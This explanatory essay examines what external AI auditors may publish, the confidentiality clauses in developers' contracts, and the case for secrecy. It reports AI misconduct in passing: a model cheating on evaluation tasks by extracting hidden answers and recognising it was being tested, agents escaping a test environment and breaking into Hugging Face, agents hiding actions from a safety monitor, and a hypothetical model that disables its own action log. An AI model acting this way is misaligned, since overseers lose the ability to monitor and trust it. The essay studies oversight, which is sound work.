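# What external AI auditors may publish, and what the public cannot learn about deployed AI systems

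## Who audits AI companies and who reads the results

In an external audit of an AI company, an outside organisation examines the company's AI systems or its safety practices. The companies in question develop the most capable general-purpose models, and the best known are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They test their own models before release and publish part of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Outside organisations repeat or extend some of these tests. A few also get access to material that customers cannot see, such as unreleased versions of a model, the model's written reasoning or internal safety documents. In return, they sign contracts that limit what they may publish.

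External auditing of AI companies dates from about 2023 and has no agreed terminology. This causes confusion because readers expect much more from an audit than from an evaluation.

### Evaluation, methodology review and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definitions. Its several dozen authors include staff of the evaluation organisations. The paper defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a model, a system built on it or the organisation that runs it. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company says it spent on training. Assessment means either activity or both. An audit is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that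 the stated information is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. For the most capable AI systems, the paper also requires that auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information.

Most of what outsiders publish about AI models is evaluation. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the testers discarded those attempts. It considered none of these estimates robust. It still judged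 that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and that an auditor in the strict sense would have had to check.

In a methodology review, the developer runs the tests and outside reviewers judge how well it did so. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and train further. Before the release, OpenAI trained the model towards harmful use to find out whether a malicious actor could bring it to the level that the company calls "High" in biology or hacking. Over several weeks, outside reviewers studied the method and the results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others. The company argued that hardly anyone outside the large laboratories has the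 infrastructure to run such experiments. That is plausible, but it also means that the reviewers relied on evidence OpenAI had produced. OpenAI lists expert probing, a less formal kind of evaluation, as a separate form of outside work. Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey, for example on how much it would help a novice in biology.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, auditing as they define it did not yet exist, although they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Most of the work that news reports and political statements call auditing is evaluation or methodology review, but the organisations that do it are commonly called external auditors all the same. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 commits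 their companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so an evaluator is enough to meet it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations only as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. When OpenAI engaged four outside assessors in November 2026, the commentator thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them would check whether the company keeps to its own safety practices and commitments.

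### The organisations

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide when he spoke to NPR.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) focuses on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own over a longer period. It relies mainly on donations and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it makes considerable use of the free model access they provide. Redwood Research is another nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI systems. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, its term for an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in 2026, and it also offers a tool for monitoring agents. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory whose head of governance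 chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. Irregular is a security company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that is trying to work out how to make outside auditing of the most capable AI effective and universal. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release by arrangement with the developers.

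Who pays for an audit varies. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline the compensation.

### Four readers

An external auditor's findings might reach the developer's staff, its board, a government or the public. Staff can repair a fault, and directors can hold back a release that management wants. A government can demand changes or warn other companies. Members of the public can press for a law or decide whether to trust the product. Nothing ensures that a finding that reaches one of these groups will reach the next.

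In a review in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. Their findings included a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to strike sensitive information. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

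Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of the four assessors of November 2026. It will report its findings primarily to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of them. According to thezvi, Transluce, an assessor in the same round, may not tell the public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full, unredacted report to boards, company executives and, in some cases, regulators, with a summarised or redacted version for everyone else. Governments already have direct access through their own institutes. UK AISI and CAISI have identified safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then addressed before release. Such fixes protect users even if they are never made public, but they give outsiders no way to judge how serious the problems were.

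The public depends mostly on system cards and on whatever the auditor may publish separately. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though it shows evaluators its summaries of their work before release. In its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it includes outside findings in the cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

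### Deployment, inside and outside the company

Brundage and colleagues define deploying a system as making it available for direct, economically relevant use by internal or external parties. This definition is more useful here than the common one, which covers only release, because it includes internal use. A company can deploy a system internally months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, for instance by having unreleased agents work on its own code. Someone who tests only public products will learn little about such systems. Outsiders have begun to examine them. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

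An assessment usually takes place over a few days shortly before a public release and covers the model as it is then. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the model Astra but got four, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

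After an AI system is released, its developer adjusts the model and the software around it, and people find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They observe that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access needed to reassess them. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically once those conditions no longer hold.

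Testing just before release can also come too late. In a September 2026 post listed on its blog, Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught that summer's most serious incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the developer with an employee's access, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it provides such evaluations. METR reached a similar conclusion from its own test results. GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness that it was being evaluated, and METR warned that later models might behave well in tests only because they had learned to evade detection. METR believes that a conventional pre-release test cannot rule this out and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

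### From the pilots of 2023 to the disputes of 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. In the first half of that year, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to bring out hidden abilities), and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI disclosed both restrictions in the GPT-4 system card.

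Many people still mistook these exercises for audits. METR later said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had never meant to claim that it had. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and denied that they had provided meaningful oversight. METR did all the work under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, so of the four readers, only the developer was certain to hear of a bad result. Nobody had formally committed to letting the results influence the decision to release.

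Even this access seems to have lapsed for a time. In 2024 a critic who tracked the laboratories' safety practices complained that they hardly used external evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access since the pilots, and the critic knew of only one recent case in which a developer had shared a model with an evaluator before release, when Google DeepMind gave the UK institute minimal access. Soon afterwards the critic added a correction that outside groups had also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and had been able to turn down its safety filters. The critic distinguished evaluation from red-teaming, in which a company invites specialists to provoke bad behaviour from a model for perhaps ten hours each. A team of evaluators might have spent ten thousand hours building its tests. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support.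 A commenter who wrote as a participant blamed fairly ordinary problems, such as infrastructure that Anthropic was rebuilding and contacts who kept changing, and thought that saying this much would not break the non-disclosure agreement.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, then none until GPT-4o in August 2024. After that, entries appear every few months. METR marks twelve of the fifteen as partnerships with a developer; the other three concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The evaluations became more frequent, but their legal terms changed less. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR again signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reported that the review had changed none of its conclusions. It also said that OpenAI could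 legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Few people outside the field paid attention to such terms until the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in opening the company further to outside evaluators. The White House Accord followed at the end of the month. Around the same time OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute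 over AI risks* (2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI replied that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company had suspected them of leaking its model designs to an outside safety researcher. On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. All three dismissed researchers called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made essentially the same criticism; the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.

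## What confidentiality contracts stop an auditor from saying

On 19 November 2025, a year before the disputed agreements of November 2026, OpenAI published three passages from its contracts with outside assessors. They appear in an appendix to its post on external testing, where OpenAI calls them "illustrative excerpts" from agreements on pre-release testing. The passages fill little more than a page, but readers can work out from them roughly what an auditor may say about a dangerous finding, and when.

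The passages seem to come from more than one agreement. The "Research Publications" and "Confidential Information" clauses both refer to the outside party as the "Supplier", which suggests a contract for services. An exceptions clause with no heading refers instead to a "Researcher", a "Disclosing Party" and a "Receiving Party". This clause is the most generous of the passages and includes a two-year time limit. An assessor who signed the supplier terms cannot count on having this clause.

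### The clauses

The confidentiality clause conventionally covers whatever the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research while doing the work. It also covers the "Supplier Work Product". The excerpts do not define this term, but it presumably includes what the assessor produces for the engagement, such as test results and draft reports. If so, any fault the assessor discovers using its own methods and test questions is OpenAI's confidential information from the start.

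The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an auditor needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much control OpenAI had over the text. OpenAI sometimes gives permission, as it evidently did for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor without it would have to leave that information out, and its report would appear more independent than it was.

The publication clause widens the definition again to include OpenAI's unreleased models and their outputs, including any work product that the assessor created or discovered by using them. An unreleased model is any version or snapshot (a copy saved during training, also called a checkpoint) that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the assessor's proposed publication date. The status of a result can therefore change after the test, because it depends on whether the model is public by that date.

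An assessor may use its work product for research, academic publication and education, but only if the use is non-commercial, no confidential information is disclosed without advance written permission, and OpenAI approves any publication or disclosure in writing beforehand. Under the clause, either the assessor "retains" this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right, so under some agreements the results apparently belong to OpenAI. The approval requirement is the broadest condition because it applies even to a text that contains no confidential information.

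OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds. The excerpts also don't set a deadline for the decision, require reasons for a refusal or provide for an appeal, so an assessor who gets no answer cannot publish. OpenAI lists work it has approved, including METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on the model o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5, so the approval right is not a blanket ban. The list doesn't show how often OpenAI has refused approval or how much assessors cut to get it, and an assessor would probably need permission to reveal that too.

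The confidentiality clause has the usual exceptions for information that becomes public through no fault of the assessor, that the assessor can show it already had, or that it receives from someone entitled to share it. If OpenAI describes a finding in a system card, the assessor may therefore treat that description as public, but not the details OpenAI left out. The assessor must also take reasonable precautions against leaks. METR (2026) has published some of its precautions. Its systems escalate security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours or more, and it commissions or conducts security tests and audits at least once a year.

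Under the exceptions clause, the duty of secrecy ends two years after a piece of information is disclosed, unless the information is a trade secret, in which case the duty lasts as long as the secret does. In US law a trade secret is, roughly, information that has value because others lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A new training method would easily qualify. It is debatable whether a model's dangerous behaviour does, and an auditor who publishes it after two years in the mistaken belief that it doesn't qualify breaks the contract. The clause also exempts results in a noncommercial publication that come from a generally available version of the technology, and anything that assessor staff with no access to OpenAI's information developed independently.

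Only the exceptions clause deals with disclosure required by law or court order. The assessor may comply, but it must try to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's instruction to keep evidence out of public view), and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The exception would not cover an assessor that volunteers a warning to a regulator, because the law permits such a warning but does not require it. That assessor would have to look for protection in whistleblower law.

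### A hazard found in March

Suppose an evaluator testing a checkpoint discovers that the model sometimes switches off the log of its actions when a task goes wrong. Under the supplier terms, the evaluator may tell only OpenAI. The confidentiality clause forbids disclosure "to others", which includes journalists, government institutes, and competing developers whose models may have the same fault. If OpenAI has not announced the model, the evaluator cannot confirm that it exists.

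Now suppose that OpenAI releases exactly this snapshot in May. The publication clause no longer treats the model as unreleased, but a supplier's findings are still work product, which the confidentiality clause covers whether or not the model is public, and the supplier still needs written approval to publish them. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey support this reading. OpenAI wrote that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the released model independently, but that results from testing before release fall under the non-disclosure agreement or require prior approval. However, an evaluator whose contract contains the exceptions clause can argue that the March result comes from a version that is now generally available, and publish it in a noncommercial paper without asking.

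The cautious course for both is to repeat the test on the public model, though this still carries some risk for the supplier. The confidentiality clause forbids it to use confidential information for anything except its work for OpenAI, and it knows to look at the log only because of the March finding. On a strict reading, designing a new test around that knowledge would be a breach. An evaluator who runs the same set of tests on every public model, and had the set before March, is less likely to be in breach.

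The repeat may also fail because auditors can see more than customers do. For the tests of GPT-5, OpenAI gave some assessors versions without the usual safeguards. It let several others read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which may be the only place where scheming or deliberate underperformance is visible. It has also provided helpful-only models, which answer any request, however harmful. These models are not meant for the public, so whatever an auditor learns from them would stay confidential even after the ordinary version goes on sale. Under these terms, a release is least likely to let auditors publish the findings that required the deepest access.

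OpenAI might instead continue training after March and release a changed snapshot in May. It did this with GPT-4, and for o3, released in 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that assessors had tested early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. In that case, the March checkpoint never becomes public, and its outputs remain confidential under the supplier terms. The exceptions clause, which permits some publication, expressly excludes results from versions that OpenAI did not make generally available.

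If the changed model still switches off its log, the evaluator can find the fault again and publish it, though the same doubts apply about using what it already knew. If the fault does not reappear, the evaluator has nothing it can publish without OpenAI's approval, and readers may never learn that there was a fault. Readers who don't know about it cannot ask whether OpenAI removed the cause or only taught the model to behave during tests. The evaluator also cannot correct OpenAI if the system card describes the March behaviour too mildly.

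The ban is hardest to escape if OpenAI keeps the model for internal use, because there is no public version on which to repeat the test and no launch that would prompt a system card. A supplier can only ask for written consent, and without it may have to stay silent indefinitely while an agent that can switch off its own log works inside the company. With the exceptions clause, an evaluator could speak after two years about anything that is not a trade secret, but by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times. It is also not quite clear when the two years begin, because the clause counts from the disclosure of the information, and nobody disclosed the fault to the evaluator who discovered it.

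The published excerpts do not require the evaluator to warn anyone, including a government or the public, in any of these cases. Nor do they require OpenAI to repair the fault, tell its board or mention the matter in a system card. Such duties may exist elsewhere, for example in a developer's own policies. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it notifies the US government when a model requires safeguards at ASL-3 or above, a level in its safety policy. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the model, so it would not be triggered by an outside evaluator who thinks Anthropic has set the level too low.

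### Terms at other developers

In October 2026 Reuters described a contract it had seen that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Reuters did not name the developer. The contract appears to give the developer less power than OpenAI's publication clause does, because the firm needs consent only for particular pieces of information, not for the whole report. How much less depends on how the contract defines confidential information. If the definition includes the evaluator's own results, as the one in OpenAI's supplier terms does, the firm can publish almost nothing without consent.

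OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. This seems to conflict with the written-approval clause it had published eleven months earlier. The terms may have changed, or OpenAI may have meant only the embedded evaluations it was then negotiating.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed developers about the publication terms for external tests of their most capable public model. Companies could tick all the arrangements that applied, ranging from publication without the company's approval to findings that remain internal. In July 2025, only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI responded, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous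 capabilities before release, so it had no publication terms to report.

Zhipu ticked four arrangements, including a commitment to reproduce an independent report without redactions and publication by the company after possible redactions. Both could be true if they apply to different evaluators. Outsiders cannot check this, because Zhipu wrote that it intended to share its model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them.

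OpenAI also ticked several boxes, but its response is the most useful because it added explanations. These distinguish between released and unreleased models, and they show that evaluators also need some confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies keep records of what evaluators type into a model and what comes back. OpenAI offered to keep no records on request where technically feasible, but admitted that this was not always possible before a release. A developer that keeps these records can see an evaluator's test questions and may know the results before the evaluator reports them. The published contract excerpts contain no explicit protection against this.

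Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies responded to the winter edition. Anthropic, now among them, referred to its system cards and transparency website for its external tests and added no written explanation of what testers may publish.

Anthropic became more forthcoming in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish, much like OpenAI's suppliers. Those in the two higher tiers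 see more and need no approval, though Anthropic can demand redactions, which they may challenge in public.

The extent of this freedom depends on what Anthropic may redact. Reuters calls the redactions "narrowly defined". METR, which has the highest tier of access, described them more broadly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It said that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. If METR's description is accurate, Anthropic cannot stop the report, but it can remove any evidence that METR could have obtained only through its inside access.

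The evidence on Google and Meta comes from a single project, METR's pilot assessment of the agents that four companies use internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement as reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the draft was sent as notice, not for approval, although METR made minor edits in response to comments. METR designed this process itself, so it is a poor guide to the contracts that Google or Meta would draw up for an ordinary test.

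### Researchers who sign no contract

Many people who study AI models never sign a confidentiality agreement. They use the public product and accept its terms of service like any other customer. These terms usually govern how people may use the product, for example whether they may try to get around its safeguards. They do not make a researcher's findings confidential, but a developer can close the account of someone who breaks the terms, and may threaten to sue.

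In 2024 scholars called for "safe harbours" to protect this kind of work. A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and a technical one is a promise not to block their access to the product. Many speakers supported such protections at an October 2024 workshop convened by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the organisation Humane Intelligence. According to Freedom to Tinker, they drew a comparison with software security, which has developed legal protections, reporting channels and rewards for people who find faults.

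Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind began as a penetration tester, someone who attacks computer systems to find their weaknesses. That profession has rules about whom to tell about a vulnerability and when. For AI models, he said, he wrote a paper and put it online. If a fault in a model also affects companies that build products on it, it is unclear whom a researcher should inform. Unlike the evaluator in the example, a researcher without a contract who found the fault with the log in a public model could publish it at once, but would have no established way to warn those affected first.

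It is unclear how far the large developers have changed their terms since then, but an episode from August 2025 shows how much discretion they have. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5, and Anthropic's terms do not allow other companies to build competing products with Claude. Anthropic promised to keep access open for evaluation and safety work, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, a Greek article based on Wired and TechCrunch. OpenAI replied that its use of the models was normal in the industry. The exception was sensible, but Anthropic made it for one large competitor after a dispute. A safe harbour would bind the developer in advance, and independent researchers could rely on it too.

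### The wish to be invited back

An auditor may also hold back when no contract requires it to. A few companies develop the most capable models and choose who examines them, so an auditor that offends one of these companies risks losing access to a large share of the models it studies. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access has a downside.

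METR has been unusually frank about how the need for good working relationships affects its work. In its pilot with the four companies, that need influenced the design of the process, including the option to leave without the public finding out. It also affected smaller decisions, such as setting "a relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction and, in some cases, not making an unflattering claim. METR and Redwood were under a similar pressure when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but told readers that their worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

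This restraint is weaker than a contractual ban because no court would enforce it and an auditor can choose to ignore it. It is also harder to detect. Outsiders can read a contract clause once someone publishes it, and an auditor with the right to do so can report that the developer removed a passage, but readers can't tell from the text that an auditor held back a claim it never wrote down. The two restraints can also reinforce each other, since an auditor who needs written approval has a reason to leave out whatever it expects the developer to refuse. Deleting the approval clause would remove that reason, but the developer would still decide which auditors get access next time.

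## The argument for confidentiality, premise by premise

Read on its own, OpenAI's approval clause is hard to defend, but there is a serious argument for it. Put together from what developers and researchers on secure access have written, it runs as follows:

1. A useful audit needs non-public information.
2. Publishing some of this information would do harm by exposing trade secrets, security weaknesses or dangerous knowledge.
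3. An outsider cannot reliably tell which parts are harmful.
4. Developers admit auditors voluntarily, and would admit fewer without control over publication.

Therefore the developer should approve what the auditor publishes.

All four premises are at least partly true. The conclusion is more doubtful, because approval is the strongest of several possible rights, and the premises justify it only where the weaker ones would fail. A notice right lets the developer see the draft and object to it, but not block it. A right of redaction lets the developer remove particular passages.

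### Why auditors need non-public information

How much an auditor can find out depends on its access to the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator asks the model questions and sees its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and often the ability to fine-tune the model. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training data and the developer's internal test results.

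Some faults are very hard to find from outside. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave, and a tester with only black-box access would have to guess the phrase. A tester who can see the model's gradients, which measure how strongly small changes in the input affect the output, has a better chance of finding the phrase. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

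Evaluators also need access to training data to tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen similar ones. For example, GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing graphics. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that people had already posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, so the model may have seen similar drawings in training.

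Other questions concern the company more than the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the agents AI companies use internally had the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without humans knowing. METR could investigate this only because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and described how they used them.

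Some assessments need less than this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of its members, which develop the most capable models. The Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough for assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods.

Much non-public information is harmless. An evaluator needs to know exactly which version of a model it tested, because the developer could otherwise show it a safer version than the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Auditors' need for non-public information is therefore a good reason to give them access, but it does not by itself justify keeping their results secret.

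### Three kinds of harm

The three harms differ in who suffers them and how long they last.

Trade secrets are worth a lot of money in this industry. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor that learned a new training method from an audit report would save months of research. Theft does happen. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputers, and OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models by querying them at scale. Hurel and colleagues use both cases to illustrate the danger, but one concerns an employee and the other a customer, and neither involved information published by an auditor.

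Companies also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues mention that a developer may keep its training data private to avoid copyright claims or to hide the mishandling of personal data. An audit report that exposed this would harm the company, but the public has no interest in preventing that harm.

Security weaknesses are a stronger reason for confidentiality, because publishing them can hurt people outside the company. Someone who knows how a safeguard works will find it easier to get around. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that reviewers need complete documentation of safeguards, but warns that the details could enable exploitation. The reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring system found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. If they had published instructions before OpenAI fixed the fault, anyone could have used them, perhaps including later models trained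 on published text. But the danger mostly ends once the fault is fixed, so security weaknesses usually justify delaying publication and rarely justify preventing it.

Dangerous knowledge, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, stays dangerous. It mainly threatens third parties, and it may come from the auditor, since tests of biological or hacking abilities can themselves contain harmful material. Hardly anyone wants auditors to publish such material, but people disagree about how much else auditors should have to withhold to keep it secret.

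Audit results in general seem to be among the less sensitive things an auditor handles. Hurel and colleagues rated seven types of access by how much each contributes to risks such as theft of the model or tampering with it. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, and access to evaluation data and results as among the least dangerous, along with querying the model. Evaluation data and results received medium ratings for helping others reconstruct the model's capabilities and for helping them bypass its safeguards, and a high rating only for accidental exposure. The ratings are expert judgements, which the researchers call indicative. Developers' staff took part in the workshops behind them and Google supported the project, so a bias against developers is unlikely.

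### The danger of outside access

Giving outsiders access is risky even if they never publish anything. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app the researcher had built with AI silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and used the key over three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of computing credits on public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations often use large amounts of credit.

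In May, METR came under a longer attack from hackers who may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible. METR had meant the database behind the viewer to contain only non-sensitive material, but it accidentally included some outputs of sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same part of the system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the bug, and believes that no one accessed sensitive information in either incident.

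Tests can also go wrong. In several cyber tests in 2026, models run by outside testing partners reached the systems of real companies, and the public learned of it late. METR said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of an agent hacking a third party. A developer that gives a capable model to a partner depends on the partner's precautions, but the developer's own precautions may be no better. OpenAI, for example, failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

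These cases show that developers should be careful about whom they admit and on what conditions. They are poor evidence for a right to approve publications, which would have prevented none of them, because a stolen key or a badly isolated test environment does its damage before anyone writes a report. Such a right might even make matters worse if a developer used it to keep an accident like these quiet.

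More suitable precautions exist. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls including access that expires automatically, secure environments from which nobody can export data, and security checks on evaluators. They also say contracts should require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, report breaches and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. They don't recommend a general right to approve publications, but this doesn't mean they reject one, because they were concerned with securing access and dealt with publication only in passing.

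The Frontier Model Forum likewise asks for strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and access limited to the minimum necessary. It also lists comprehensive reporting of results as a mark of a good assessment, and calls for protocols that let evaluators share findings while protecting proprietary information. Approval would be one such protocol, but the Forum does not ask for it.

### Can an outsider tell what is harmful?

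Even a careful auditor can reveal confidential information without realising it. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its internal dimensions. Under the policy described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff learn that confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information by exclusion. A calendar event's title on a meeting-room display or a bet on a public prediction market can also reveal information. The sensitive outputs in METR's database show that even a cautious organisation can put information in the wrong place.

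Publishing too much is also harder to correct than withholding too much, because a developer can release more later but nobody can take back a published secret. This is probably the best reason for letting the more cautious party make the final decision about what to publish.

But auditors sort information all the time. METR assigns it to six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" even when both speakers know which one it is. New employees face mock questioning to practise deflecting sensitive questions. Staff may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no laboratory is close to a certain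 capability. Developers evidently rely on this discipline, since METR's staff talk to outsiders every day without having each conversation approved.

In some areas, the auditor is the better judge. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified fields, where developers may lack the data or expertise. A specialist in infectious diseases can judge the danger of a laboratory protocol better than an AI company's lawyers can. The company is the better judge of its trade secrets, because an outsider often doesn't know what its competitors have already worked out.

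A fixed list of protected categories could take account of this without giving the developer power over the whole report. The list might include model weights, unpublished training methods, release dates, the working details of safeguards and instructions for causing mass harm. The auditor could publish anything else after giving notice. METR's own rules already do something similar by classing information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents as highly sensitive.

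The categories on the list can be general, and the developer can read the draft and point out passages the list did not anticipate, without having a veto over publication. Such passages might describe a technique invented after the list was drawn up, or reveal a secret to a reader who combines several harmless facts. METR showed its account of the two attacks to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

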